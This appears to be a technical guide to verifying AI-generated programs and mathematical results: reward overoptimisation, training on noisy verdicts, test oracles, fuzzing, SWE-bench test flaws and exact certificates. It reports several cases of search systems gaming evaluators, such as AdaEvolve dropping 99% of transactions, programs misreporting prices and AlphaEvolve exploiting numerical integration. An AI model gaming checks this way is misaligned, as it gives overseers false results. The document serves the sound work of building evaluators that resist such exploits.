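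Larger proxies and more training data gave better gold scores. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies were hardly better than chance. A penalty for drifting from the original model, like the one in the RLVR objective, had much the same effect as stopping early, though this result may depend on the training settings. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning curve also fits methods that train directly on preferences, without a separate reward model. A quadratic in *d* fitted about as well, so the evidence for a rise and fall is stronger than the evidence for either exact formula.

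More recent work asks how much optimisation a given amount of preference data can support. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, show that the achievable true gain grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min\{\ln M,\; K\}}$$

where *M* is the number of comparisons in the training data and *K* is the allowed divergence from the original model. Once *K* exceeds ln *M*, further optimisation has no more information to draw on. Data helps slowly, too: going from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles ln *M* and raises the ceiling by only about 40%. In experiments with up to 300,000 comparisons, this formula fitted the peak gold scores far better than growth in proportion to *M* or its square root. With the smallest proxy, a plain logarithm fitted almost equally well. The judge of true quality was again a large reward model, so nobody has yet confirmed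 the law with human preferences.

A learned reward can also fail much more abruptly than in these smooth curves. *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?* (2026) reports training a model on scores from a fixed network that grades the steps of a mathematical solution. The model stopped marking its final answers in the required way, and accuracy fell to 4.3%. Adding the verifier's reward for correct answers did not prevent the collapse. When the network supplied only a baseline for judging the verifier's reward, training worked as well as with the verifier alone.

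These curves are directly relevant when the evaluator contains a model judge or a formula fitted to an expert's choices. In such cases it makes sense to score the current best candidate at intervals with a measure the search never uses, and to stop the search when that score begins to fall. The curves don't predict what a code search will do when the evaluator is a test suite, because a test suite is not a learned model.

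### Training a model on faulty verdicts

When a model learns from a verifier's verdicts, a false accept rewards a wrong answer and makes it more likely, while a false reject withholds the reward from a right one. False rejects matter most on hard problems, where the model may produce only one correct answer in a batch. If the verifier rejects that answer along with the wrong ones, every answer in the batch gets the same score and the model learns nothing from the problem.

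Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out how much of this training can tolerate. They studied group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), in which the model writes several answers to one problem and training reinforces those that score above the group's average. Let *w* be the share of wrong answers. With *a* and *f* as before, *w* changes over time as

$$\frac{dw}{dt} = -\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma}\,w^2(1-w)^2, \qquad J = a - f$$

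where η is the learning rate and σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. Everything except *J* is positive, so the sign of *J* decides the outcome. If the verifier accepts right answers more often than wrong ones, *J* is positive and the wrong answers die out. If it accepts wrong ones more often, they take over. Training therefore fails when the false-accept and false-reject rates add up to more than 100%, and at exactly 100% it goes nowhere.

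The theory predicts that errors below that threshold slow learning but don't change the final result. False rejects slow the last stage in particular, where the share of wrong answers shrinks in proportion to 1/*t* instead of 1/*t*². Rad and colleagues tested the threshold by flipping verdicts at random while training a 3-billion-parameter model on Python problems. Accuracy on held-out problems rose when *J* was positive and fell when it was negative.

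This is far more lenient than the requirement for selection. The verifier in the first example has *J* = 0.94, so it works well for training, even though half of the answers it accepts at the outset are wrong. Training depends on how often each kind of answer passes. A correct answer is 95 times as likely to pass as a wrong one, so the share of correct answers grows, and precision rises with it.

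However, that holds only if the errors are spread roughly at random over the wrong answers. Suppose instead that the 1% of wrong answers that pass all use one trick, which passes every time, while correct answers pass 95% of the time. Training then favours the trick over correct answers. As the trick spreads among the wrong answers, *f* climbs from 1% towards 100% and *J* falls towards −0.05. The equation still gives the right direction at each moment, but an error rate measured before training no longer applies.

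Cai and colleagues found failures well short of the threshold in their experiments. The table gives the average percentage of correct answers across six sets of mathematics problems, before and after training.

| Model | Source of the verdicts | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Rule-based checker | 20.3 | 31.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Model judge | 20.3 | 27.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Artificial errors that depend on answer format | 20.3 | 17.6 |
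| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | Rule-based checker | 12.6 | 15.9 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | Model judge | 12.6 | 8.7 |

In the third row, the false-accept rate was 20%, and the false-reject rate was 5% for some answer formats and 45% for others. *J* was therefore between 0.35 and 0.75. The theory with constant rates predicts slow but successful learning in that range, but the model ended up worse than before. One likely reason is that the verdict depended on the exact text of the answer, so a misjudged answer got the same wrong verdict every time and repetition could not average the error out.

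The rule-based checker mostly errs by rejecting correct answers written in an unexpected form. Model judges are more likely to accept wrong answers. Cai and colleagues cite tests in which opening an answer with a stock phrase about solving the problem step by step produced false-accept rates of 35% to 67%. All four models they trained did better on average with the checker than with the judge. This is consistent with false accepts being the more harmful error, though the checker and the judge also differ in other ways.

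If the error rates are known, training can correct for them. One method replaces each reward *r* (1 for accepted, 0 for rejected) with (*r* − *f*)/*J*, where *f* is the false-accept rate and *J* is 1 minus the sum of the false-accept and false-reject rates. With 10% false accepts and 20% false rejects, an accepted answer counts as 1.29 and a rejected one as −0.14, and the average over many verdicts equals the true reward. The correction has to bypass GRPO's usual rescaling of rewards, which would cancel it. It becomes unstable when *J* is small, because dividing by a small number magnifies every error.

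A second method needs only the false-reject rate. Cai and colleagues estimate this rate during training by having a small language model recheck a sample of rejected answers. In the experiment with format-dependent errors, the two corrections raised the final score from 17.6 to 31.2 and 31.9. Accepting the rejected answers that the language model approved worked less well, and on three of the four models it did worse than using the rule-based checker without correction.

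### Search method or more attempts

The same reasoning applies to claims that one search method is better than another. A method that tries more candidates has more chances to find a good program, but also more chances to get a lucky measurement or exploit a fault in the evaluator. Oved and colleagues examined this in *Evolution or Illusion?* with three evolutionary methods, OpenEvolve, EvoX and AdaEvolve. They gave each method 40 independent runs of 200 iterations on five tasks, all using the same small language model, gpt-5-mini.

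Published comparisons often use a single run, but here the ranking changed with the number of runs. On Cloudcast, a task about sending data cheaply between cloud regions, EvoX came last when judged by one run and first by the best of 40. On a transaction-scheduling task, AdaEvolve did best with about 40 iterations per run, so the remaining 160 would have been better used for new runs.

AdaEvolve's best score on that task was more than four times any earlier result, but it came from a fault in the evaluator. The program scheduled one transaction out of every 100 and dropped the rest, and the validity check did not detect this. Two of the 40 runs ended this way, so a single run would have had a 5% chance of exploiting the fault, and the best of ten runs would have had a 44% chance of doing so.

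In *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens*, Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026) then compared the three methods with plain sampling, in which the model writes each program from the task description alone. Such comparisons usually give each method the same number of candidates. But an evolutionary prompt also contains earlier programs, so an evolutionary candidate used about six times as many tokens (the units of text that a model reads and writes) as an independent sample. The table shows the best evolutionary score divided by the best sampling score when both used the same number of tokens, after Oved and colleagues removed the exploits they found. Each range covers the three methods.

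| Task | gpt-5-mini | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Heilbronn triangle (geometry) | 1.23–1.28 | 1.17–1.26 (Claude Haiku 4.5) |
| Circle packing (geometry) | 1.01–1.04 | 1.01–1.07 (Claude Haiku 4.5) |
| Cloudcast | 0.99–1.05 | 1.53–1.59 (Gemini 2.5 Flash) |
| Transaction scheduling | 1.02–1.04 | 1.15–1.25 (Gemini 2.5 Flash) |
| PRISM (scheduling for language-model servers) | 1.00 | 1.06–1.15 (Gemini 2.5 Flash) |

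With gpt-5-mini, evolution beat sampling by 5% or less in 12 of the 15 pairs of task and method, so sampling alone could achieve most of what evolution did on four of the five tasks. With Gemini the advantage was much larger, averaging 30%, so the value of evolution depends on the model as well as the task. The comparison stops where the independent samples ran out. At that point evolution was still improving while sampling had mostly levelled off, so longer searches would probably favour evolution more. A small percentage gain can also be useful on a task such as circle packing, where geometry limits the score.

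Checking the winning programs changed the paper's results more than equalising tokens did, although the title emphasises tokens. Comparing methods at equal tokens instead of equal numbers of candidates reduced evolution's average advantage with gpt-5-mini only from 9% to 7%. In transaction scheduling, removing the exploit reduced AdaEvolve's apparent advantage from a factor of 5.06 to 1.02. In the worst run, the 69 best distinct programs all used the same exploit. On Cloudcast, some programs misreported the prices on which the evaluator based its score. Rerunning them reproduced the false score exactly, and only a comparison with the real network data exposed it.

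Plain sampling also has this problem, because it produces about six times as many candidates for the same number of tokens, and the verifier has to judge all of them.

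## Checking correctness with tests

For ordinary code, the verifier is usually a test suite. A test needs an input and a way to tell whether the output is right. A computer can generate millions of inputs, but it can check the outputs only if it has some source of right answers. Software engineers call such a source a test oracle, and they call the difficulty of finding one the oracle problem.

In *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, Barr, Harman and colleagues call an oracle sound if it never accepts anything wrong, and complete if it never rejects anything right. In general an oracle can't be both, so an engineer has to pick an oracle whose errors the task can tolerate.

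### Ways to judge an output

The most familiar oracle is a list of inputs paired with their correct outputs. For a sorting routine, one entry might pair [3, 1, 2] with [1, 2, 3]. Such lists are easy to read, but each entry takes a person's time, so the lists tend to be short and the inputs easy, and faulty programs can pass. *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (Liu, Xia and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which ChatGPT had to write a program that returns the elements two lists have in common, sorted and without duplicates. Its program sorted the elements and then turned the result into a Python set, which doesn't preserve order. Small numbers often come out of a set in ascending order, so the program passed every original test. It failed on an input whose common elements were 1, 6 and 8.

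A reference implementation, such as Python's `sorted` in the earlier evaluator, saves people from working out the answers by hand. Differential testing compares a candidate's outputs with the reference's. In an optimisation loop, the baseline can often serve as the reference, because the candidate should do the same job faster. For GPU code, the comparison needs a numerical tolerance, because two correct routines can round differently.

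The reference can itself be wrong. The ChatGPT example comes from HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming tasks, each with a reference solution. Liu and colleagues found defects in 18 of these solutions. One, meant to recognise valid dates, lacked a pair of brackets and so rejected the 31st of every month. A verifier built on it would fail every correct candidate on any test that used 31 December. Liu and colleagues found the defects by writing their own solutions and comparing them with the originals. They also had to exclude inputs that the task didn't allow, because two correct programs may handle such an input differently and the comparison would then produce a false reject. For 83 of the tasks, they wrote explicit conditions that every input must meet.

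Property-based testing needs no reference. The engineer states properties that must hold for every valid input, and a tool generates inputs and looks for one that breaks them. Two properties are enough to define sorting, as in this test for Hypothesis, a Python library:

```python
@given(st.lists(st.integers(0, 9)))
def test_sort(items):
    original = list(items)            # copy before the candidate runs
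    result = candidate(items)
    assert all(a <= b for a, b in zip(result, result[1:]))  # ascending
    assert Counter(result) == Counter(original)             # same items
```

Both properties are necessary. An empty list is in ascending order, so a routine that always returned an empty list would pass the first check. Testing properties also removes the false reject from the earlier example of customer records, because a check on dates and contents accepts records with equal dates in any order. However, nobody may think of the property that matters. *Agentic Property-Based Testing* (2025) describes an AI agent that reads a Python module, looks for properties that the code is supposed to have, and writes Hypothesis tests for the most promising ones. Older tools infer properties from recorded runs of the program, but some of these properties hold only by coincidence. Barr and colleagues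 cite a study in which people misjudged half of the incorrect properties.

Sometimes nobody knows the right output for any input of interest, often because the program exists to compute it. A test may still be able to check a known relation between two outputs, which is called metamorphic testing. If a program *p* computes the exponential function *e<sup>x</sup>*, then *p*(0.3) × *p*(−0.3) must equal 1, and the test can check this without knowing the correct value of either output. The method also works for non-numerical programs such as search engines, which should return at least as many pages for "cats or dogs" as for "cats". When outputs vary from run to run, the test can compare statistics over many runs.

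Relations rule out fewer wrong programs than the other methods do. A program that returns 1 for every input satisfies the exponential relation, and so does one that computes 2<sup>*x*</sup>. The first is about as fast as a program can be, so a search that relied on this relation alone would probably return it. Checking one known value as well, such as *p*(1) ≈ 2.718, rules out both.

Crashes, deadlocks and memory leaks are bugs in almost any program, so an evaluator can detect them without knowing what the program is for. Google Cloud recommends checking that a candidate program compiles and runs before testing anything else, and giving a score such as −10,000 to candidates that fail.

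### Generating the inputs

Once an oracle can judge any input, random generation is the simplest way to get more inputs. If a bug shows on a share *q* of them, the chance that *n* independent random tests all miss it is

$$(1-q)^n$$

A bug that appears on 1 input in 1,000 has a 37% chance of going undetected in 1,000 random tests and a 5% chance in 3,000. In general, if a bug appears on a fraction *q* of inputs, about 3/*q* tests give a 95% chance of catching it. For the 1-in-1,000 bug, reaching the false-accept rate of 1 in 20,000 from the earlier long-search example would take about 9,900 tests.

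In a search, it also matters whether every candidate gets the same inputs. If the evaluator draws 3,000 fresh inputs for each candidate, about five of 100 candidates with the bug will pass. If it draws the inputs once and reuses them, there is a 95% chance that all 100 fail and a 5% chance that all 100 pass. Fixed inputs make the scores easier to compare, but the winner needs another run on fresh inputs.

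The formula assumes that the generator produces inputs that trigger the bug at a reasonable rate. Suppose a sorting routine drops duplicates. A natural test would sort lists of ten random 32-bit integers, each with about 4.3 billion possible values. About one such list in 95 million contains a duplicate, so 3,000 tests have roughly a 1 in 32,000 chance of finding the fault. If the generator draws from the numbers 0 to 9, as in the Hypothesis test above, almost every list contains a duplicate and the first test will probably fail. A generator that produces only integers will never expose a fault that occurs only when sorting text.

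Engineers therefore add edge cases by hand, such as the empty list, a single item, items that are all equal, and the largest and smallest permitted numbers. Optimised code also creates new edge cases. A fast routine may process eight items at a time and treat the remainder separately, so lists of seven, eight and nine items run through different code. Inputs that covered every branch of the baseline can miss branches found only in the candidate.

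Fuzzing automates part of this work by feeding a program large numbers of random or altered inputs. Coverage-guided fuzzing also records which branches of the code each input reaches:

1. The fuzzer starts with a pool of valid inputs.
2. It picks one and changes it slightly, for instance by altering a byte.
3. It runs the program on the new input.
4. If the input reaches a branch that no earlier input reached, the fuzzer adds it to the pool.

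Suppose a fault lies behind a check for a particular four-byte marker at the start of a file. A random file has a 1 in 4.3 billion chance of containing the marker. If the program checks one byte after another, a file with the first byte right reaches a new branch, so the fuzzer can keep that file and work on the second byte. Each byte takes about 256 tries once the fuzzer is altering the right place. If the program compares all four bytes in one step, a partly correct marker reaches no new branch, so the fuzzer can't use coverage to find the rest. Symbolic execution needs more computation, but it treats the conditions in the code as equations and solves them for an input that passes the check.

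Liu and colleagues' EvalPlus framework, which combines generated inputs with reference solutions, was an early demonstration of how many wrong programs can pass a respected test suite. For each HumanEval task, ChatGPT wrote about 30 starting inputs, which helped where an input needed a particular structure, such as a palindrome. A program then altered these according to their type, for example by adding 1 to a number or repeating an item in a list, to produce about 1,000 more. The average number of tests per task rose from 9.6 to 764. GPT-4's pass rate fell from 88.4% to 76.2%, and ChatGPT's from 73.2% to 63.4%. Two open models that had scored no better than ChatGPT on the original tests scored higher on the expanded ones, so the weak tests had also distorted the ranking.

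### Measuring a suite by planting faults

Engineers often judge a test suite by its coverage, the share of the code that the tests run. Coverage doesn't show whether any test would notice a wrong result. Mutation testing measures this directly. A tool makes many copies of a correct program, each with one small fault, for example < changed to ≤, and runs the suite on every copy, or mutant. The mutation score is the share of faulty copies that fail at least one test:

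$$\text{mutation score} = \frac{\text{mutants that fail a test}}{\text{all mutants} - \text{equivalent mutants}}$$

Equivalent mutants are altered copies of a program that are still correct, such as a date-sorting routine that now swaps records with equal dates. No tool can identify all of them, so a person usually has to check the mutants that pass the tests.

The EvalPlus experiments compare coverage and planted faults as ways to choose tests. GPT-4 wrote one program per task, and the published pass rates imply that 20 of those programs passed the original tests but failed the full suite. Liu and colleagues then built small suites that kept only the tests needed to match the full suite on some measure.

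| Basis for choosing tests | Tests per task | Wrong GPT-4 programs caught, out of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Branches covered | 11.3 | 4 |
| Planted faults caught | 11.4 | 9 |
| Other models' wrong programs caught | 13.8 | 16 |
| All of these together | 16.1 | 17 |
| Full suite | 764 | 20 |

Twenty programs is a small sample, but the ordering makes sense. Standard planted faults are tiny slips in a correct program, whereas a language model's mistakes include misunderstandings of the task. For a search, this suggests saving wrong candidates that passed an earlier version of the evaluator and testing every new version on them. It also suggests planting the kinds of faults that a search rewards, such as a routine that skips every tenth item.

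In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) had a language model write the planted faults, which were wrong patches that looked plausible and passed the existing tests. Further tests were then written to reject each one. On SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real software problems, newly generated tests exposed at least one wrong patch in 190 tasks. Adding tests for code that earlier tests had not run raised the number of tasks to only 198, while adding tests aimed at the planted faults raised it to 251.

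### Faults in the tests of SWE-bench

SWE-bench takes its problems from 12 open-source Python projects. An AI system receives a description of a problem and the project's code, and writes a patch. The tests, which it doesn't see, come from the pull request (the proposed change) in which the developers fixed the problem. The Verified version contains tasks that software engineers screened for bad tests.

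Many wrong patches still pass. The benchmark runs only the test files that the original pull request changed. In *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025) ran all of the developers' tests on patches from three AI tools, and 7.8% of the patches that had passed now failed. They then used a language model to write tests that would distinguish a patch from the developers' own fix, and found different behaviour in 29.6% of the passing patches. A difference is not always an error, so they inspected 77 of these patches by hand and found 22 that were certainly wrong. In one case, a program reported imaginary coordinates when there were none. The patch switched off the check in the mode where this happened, so the program no longer detected imaginary coordinates in that mode when they did occur.

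Yu and colleagues' strengthened tests rejected far more, failing 2,184 (19.8%) of 11,041 passing patches from 30 leading systems. The top system's score dropped from 78.8% to 62.2%, and it fell from first place to fifth. One original test for Django, a web framework, tried only text passwords, so 25 patches passed even though they could not handle a password stored as a number. *UTBoost* (2025), an earlier attempt to add tests, had found 26 Verified tasks with insufficient tests, where 15.7% of the passing patches were wrong, but its tests rejected under 1% of the 11,041 newer patches. The number of false accepts a study finds therefore depends heavily on how thorough its tests are.

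Stronger tests can also be too strict. Yu and colleagues inspected all 500 tasks and found that their own new tests required details of the developers' fix in 53 of them. They corrected these tests before computing the 19.8%, which falls to 15.2% if the 53 tasks are left out.

The original tests often make the same mistake. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), published in February, reports an audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task. They found serious flaws in the tests or the problem description in 59.4% of them:

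- In 35.5%, the tests demanded a particular implementation. One test file for the code checker pylint imported a function called `get_annotation`, a name that the problem description never mentions, so a correct patch that used another name failed.
- In 18.8%, the tests checked things that the description didn't ask for. One pull request for the mathematics library SymPy had fixed three problems, and the task described only one of them.
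- The remaining 5.1% had other flaws.

The 59.4% comes from tasks OpenAI chose on which a model often failed, and unfair tests are one reason for failing, so the figure does not apply to the whole benchmark. It amounts to about 82 tasks, or 16% of the 500. Unfair tests also favour a model that remembers the original fix from its training data. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter that the task did not mention, and the model's reasoning referred to the Django version that had introduced it.

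OpenAI recommended a harder benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, as a replacement, but withdrew the recommendation in July 2026. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the 731 public tasks are broken. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks for closer review. AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 of these broken, and human engineers judged 249 broken. The faults included false accepts as well as false rejects. The engineers named tests that check too little as the main problem in 9.4% of all tasks, and the agents did so in 4.1%.

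The best models had passed 80.3% of these 731 tasks. If at least 27% of the tasks are broken, at most 73% are sound, so a model with that score must have passed broken tasks amounting to at least 7% of the whole set. It may have passed them because the tests were too weak, or because it guessed or remembered a hidden requirement.

These benchmarks matter to someone building an evaluator because their tests were written in the same way as a project's existing tests. Developers wrote them to check one particular change, and a reviewer also read the code. Before using such tests in a search, it is worth running them on several correct solutions with different designs and several wrong ones.

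### Choosing a method for the task

| Task | Method that suits it | Faults it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Faster version of existing code | Comparison with the old version on generated inputs | Faults that the old version already has |
| Sorting, packing or scheduling, where several answers are right | Properties checked on every output | Anything that no property mentions |
| Simulation, or other work with unknown answers | Metamorphic relations plus a few known values | Errors that preserve the relations |
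| Reading files or network messages | Coverage-guided fuzzing | Wrong outputs that cause no crash, unless another oracle checks them |
| Bug fix or new feature | Expected outputs written from the specification | Inputs that nobody thought of |

Most evaluators need more than one of these kinds of test. For the sorting routine, a sensible suite would include about 20 hand-written edge cases, checks of the two properties on several thousand generated lists, and a set of planted faults to see whether the tests catch them. All of this would run in seconds, so there is little reason to run fewer tests. For a program that takes minutes per input, a small suite may be enough, since 16 well-chosen tests in the reduced EvalPlus suites caught nearly as much as 764.

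### When one model writes both the code and the tests

Language models can write tests quickly, but if the same model writes the candidate code and the tests, both may contain the same misunderstanding. For example, if a specification says "sort by date" and the users want the newest record first, a model that assumes oldest first will write incorrect code and tests that accept it.

*On the risk of coding before testing* (2026) compared tests that a model generated after seeing faulty code with tests generated independently. The independent tests detected only 25% of the faults, and seeing the faulty code lowered that share to about 14%, according to the summary in *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* (2026).

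The expected outputs seem to be the main weakness of tests written by models. *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* (2026) gave models inputs known to trigger the faults and explicit descriptions of the intended behaviour, but the resulting test suites detected at most about 30% of faults. In a study of 24 Java projects, *Can we find bugs using LLM-generated oracles?* (2024) found that the expected outputs mostly matched what the program did, even when that was wrong. They were still better at revealing faults than those from EvoSuite, an older test generator.

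Hiding the code from a model helps it write checks based on what the program should do. *From Business Requirements to Test Assertions* (2026) asked five models to write checks from a plain-language requirement alone, and the checks agreed more closely with the requirement than with the program. The experiment covered only ten bugs, and the researchers wrote the requirements themselves. In practice, this approach also depends on correct requirements, and *Specification Grounding Drives Test Effectiveness for LLM Code* (2026) concludes that writing a correct specification still needs a person.

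Many generated tests fail because their expected output is wrong, so a common way to clean them up is to delete every test that the current code fails. *Large Language Models for Unit Test Generation* (2025), a survey, warns that this can also discard the tests that expose real defects. A person needs to look at the failures and decide whether the code or the test is at fault.

The right tests depend on the purpose of the search. If the goal is to make a program faster without changing what it does, the evaluator needs tests that record the program's present behaviour, including behaviour that someone might call a bug. If the goal is to fix a bug or add a feature, the tests should come from the specification, before any candidate exists.

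Using a different model to write the tests may reduce the overlap in mistakes, but probably doesn't remove it. In the EvalPlus experiments, tests chosen only because they caught other models' mistakes also caught 16 of GPT-4's 20 wrong programs, so different models often failed on the same inputs.

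## Checking correctness with exact arithmetic and proofs

A program can pass many tests and still fail on an input that nobody tried. For some tasks, a check can cover every input at once. For example, checking a few thousand equations shows whether a new method for matrix multiplication, a basic operation in graphics and AI, is correct.

### A certificate for matrix multiplication

The school method for multiplying two 2×2 matrices, A and B, uses eight multiplications of numbers. In 1969 Volker Strassen published a method that uses seven. It multiplies sums of entries of A by sums of entries of B, then adds and subtracts the seven products to get the entries of the answer. Two of the products are

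$$m_3 = a_{11}(b_{12} - b_{22}), \qquad m_5 = (a_{11} + a_{12})\,b_{22}$$

and their sum should be the answer's top-right entry. Multiplying out gives

$$m_3 + m_5 = a_{11}b_{12} - a_{11}b_{22} + a_{11}b_{22} + a_{12}b_{22} = a_{11}b_{12} + a_{12}b_{22}$$

which matches the definition of that entry. The two unwanted terms cancel whatever numbers the matrices contain, so one line of algebra covers every possible input.

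A computer can check a whole method in this way by comparing coefficients. Suppose the method uses *R* products. Let *u<sub>r</sub>*(*i*) be the coefficient of A's *i*-th entry in product *r*, let *v<sub>r</sub>*(*j*) be the same for B's *j*-th entry, and let *w<sub>r</sub>*(*k*) be the weight of product *r* in the answer's *k*-th entry. The method is correct if, for every *i*, *j* and *k*,

$$\sum_{r=1}^{R} u_r(i)\,v_r(j)\,w_r(k) = T(i,j,k)$$

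where *T* is 1 if the definition of the *k*-th entry includes that pair of entries and 0 if it doesn't. For 2×2 matrices there are 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 equations. The one for *a*<sub>11</sub>*b*<sub>22</sub> in the top-right entry is −1 + 1 = 0, which is the cancellation above.

For 4×4 matrices there are 16 × 16 × 16 = 4,096 equations. Applying Strassen's method twice takes 49 multiplications, and AlphaEvolve found a method that takes 48 and works for complex numbers. Checking it against all 4,096 equations requires about 400,000 multiplications, which a laptop can do in a fraction of a second. Computer scientists call such a list of checkable facts a certificate. Nobody has to trust or even read the search program that produced the method, because a wrong method would fail at least one of the equations.

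The equations must hold exactly, but a numerical search tends to produce coefficients such as 0.4999998, which satisfy them only approximately. Novikov and colleagues therefore rounded each coefficient to the nearest integer or half-integer during evaluation. Computers can store multiples of one half exactly, as well as the multiples of one eighth that result from multiplying three of them, so the check introduces no rounding error. If the rounded coefficients don't satisfy every equation, the evaluator can reject the solution.

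A certificate is valid only for the kind of arithmetic in which the equations hold. An earlier system had found a method with 47 multiplications, but only for arithmetic in which 1 + 1 = 0. In that arithmetic, a coefficient of 2 equals 0, so a method can satisfy every equation and still fail for ordinary numbers. The certificate also doesn't show that 48 multiplications is the minimum, or that the method is faster in practice. Speed also depends on additions and moving data, and one complex multiplication takes as much computation as several real ones.

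### A random check with a known error bound

Sometimes checking a single output is enough. Suppose a candidate returns a matrix C as the product of A and B. Freivalds' algorithm, the randomised test mentioned earlier, draws a vector *x* of random zeros and ones and compares A(B*x*) with C*x*. For matrices with 1,000 rows and columns, one round takes about 3 million multiplications, while computing the product by the school method takes a billion.

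The chance of missing an error is easy to bound. If C is wrong, the difference D = AB − C has some non-zero entry *d*, say in row *i* and column *j*. The check misses the error only if every entry of D*x* is zero. Entry *i* of D*x* equals *d* · *x<sub>j</sub>* plus terms that don't involve *x<sub>j</sub>*. Whatever those terms add up to, at most one of the two values of *x<sub>j</sub>* makes the total zero. A wrong matrix therefore passes one round with probability at most 1/2, and *k* independent rounds with probability at most

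$$2^{-k}$$

Twenty rounds reduce this to less than one in a million, at about 6% of the cost of redoing the multiplication.

Ordinary random tests give no such guarantee, because their chance of missing a bug depends on how many inputs trigger it, which nobody knows in advance. Freivalds' bound holds for every wrong matrix, even one built to pass, as long as the evaluator draws the vectors after the candidate has returned C. If the candidate can predict the vectors, it can return a matrix that is right only for those vectors. The bound also requires exact arithmetic, such as whole-number arithmetic. With rounded decimals, the comparison needs a tolerance, which can hide small errors. Passing the check confirms only one product, not the program that computed it, but the check is fast enough that a team could leave it running after deployment.

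### How candidates exploited approximate checks

In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues tested AlphaEvolve on 67 problems. Most of them ask for an object with the best possible score, such as a dense packing. A single object can prove a bound in only one direction. For example, AlphaEvolve found an arrangement of 593 spheres touching a central one in 11 dimensions, which proves that at least 593 fit. The best known upper bound, 868, needed a separate proof that covers all arrangements.

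Within that limit, an exact check is conclusive. For one problem about routing traffic around a ring network, the evaluator could try every possible choice of route, because 15 pairs of numbers gave only 2<sup>15</sup> = 32,768 choices. But many of the problems involve curves, shapes or arbitrary real numbers, which computers usually handle approximately, and candidates repeatedly exploited the approximation.

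This happened on the first problem they tried. Each candidate was a mathematical function, and the evaluator estimated its score by numerical integration, which uses the function's values at a limited number of points. AlphaEvolve always ended up proposing highly irregular functions that exploited this method and got impossibly high scores. Georgiev and colleagues say they would now allow only step functions with fixed step widths. The integrals then become finite sums, and the curve that determines the score consists of straight segments, so checking its corners and ends is equivalent to checking every point.

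Another case, from graph theory, was the problem of how few triangles a large graph can have if it contains a given share of all possible edges. AlphaEvolve had to supply 100 graphs, each giving a point on a chart of edges against triangles. The evaluator joined the points with straight lines and measured the area underneath, with a smaller area being better. The score soon beat the proven optimum, which is impossible for a valid answer.

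The error came from joining the points with straight lines. A graph with half of all possible edges can have no triangles, while one with two-thirds of the edges must have at least 2/9 of all possible triangles. Halfway between these two edge densities, the straight line gives a minimum of 0.111, but the proven minimum is 0.119. AlphaEvolve had placed its points so that the lines fell as far below the true curve as possible.

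The repair used two facts. Removing edges never adds triangles, and adding edges raises the minimum share of triangles by at most three times the added share of edges. For the same two points, these facts give an upper bound of 0.222 on the minimum halfway between them. That is well above the true value, but an estimate made this way can never fall below it. The estimates get closer to the true values as the points get closer together, and with the new score the search converged to the correct curve.

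Georgiev and colleagues took similar precautions on other problems:

| Problem | Weakness of a quick check | Stricter check |
|---|---|---|
| Infinite cylinders that all touch each other | Nearly parallel cylinders can exploit rounding errors | Cylinders must meet inside a box of side 100 |
| Points that lie on many lines | Rounded decimals can't settle whether a point is exactly on a line | Points with whole-number coordinates, and lines with fractions as slope and intercept |
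| Functions that change sign as early as possible | Fast arithmetic with rounded decimals is unreliable | Slower arithmetic with exact fractions |
| The largest sofa that fits round two corners in three dimensions | Geometry software accumulates errors over thousands of steps | Only small cells that stay inside the corridor throughout count towards the volume |

A stricter check can reject valid candidates or underestimate their scores. The whole-number rule rejects some valid arrangements of points and lines because they can't exist on a grid of whole numbers. The sofa check had a smaller effect. It guaranteed a volume of at least 1.81, slightly below the estimated 1.84 but above the 1.77 of the best earlier design. When exact computation is too slow, an evaluator can use an approximation whose errors only count against the candidate, as the sofa check does.

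Exact checks can also give a search too little guidance. Counting how many pairs of cylinders touch doesn't show whether a failed attempt was close, and Georgiev and colleagues found that a score based on the distances worked better. A search can use such a score to approach a solution, which a stricter check can then verify. For the spheres in 11 dimensions, once the total overlap was below about 10<sup>−20</sup>, simple mathematical results were enough to prove that an exact arrangement existed nearby.

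Without that last step, a very small error is only evidence that an exact solution exists. AlphaEvolve also searched for sets of points on a sphere such that, for a large class of formulas, the average over the points equals the average over the whole sphere. The evaluator accepted any set with an error below 10<sup>−8</sup>, and some of the accepted sets were smaller than the best known. Georgiev and colleagues call these sets high-precision candidates and leave it to future work to certify that exact solutions exist nearby.

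### Comparing old code with new on every input

An equivalence checker looks for an input on which two versions of a program give different outputs. It translates both versions into logical formulas and uses a solver, a program that searches for values satisfying a formula, to look for such an input. The solver may find one, which gives the engineer a new test case, or prove that none exists, which means the versions agree on every input.

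Suppose a candidate program saves time by deleting a test for whether |*x*| is negative. In 32-bit arithmetic that wraps around when a number gets too large, |*x*| is negative for exactly one value, −2,147,483,648, because its positive counterpart is too large to store. An evaluator would need about 13 billion random inputs for a 95% chance of trying that value, while a solver can find it almost immediately.

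Whether the deletion is a mistake depends on the programming language. C does not define the result when this calculation overflows, so a C compiler may delete the test. A checker for compilers therefore has to determine whether the new code does only what the old code allowed.

Alive2, a checker for the widely used LLVM compiler framework, works this way. It compares a function before and after an optimisation, using a written model of what each LLVM instruction means. To keep the formulas finite, it checks only a limited number of iterations of each loop, so it can miss a difference that appears later. It also can't check changes that depend on several functions at once. The solver may run out of time, typically on multiplication and division of large numbers, floating-point arithmetic or code that uses memory heavily.

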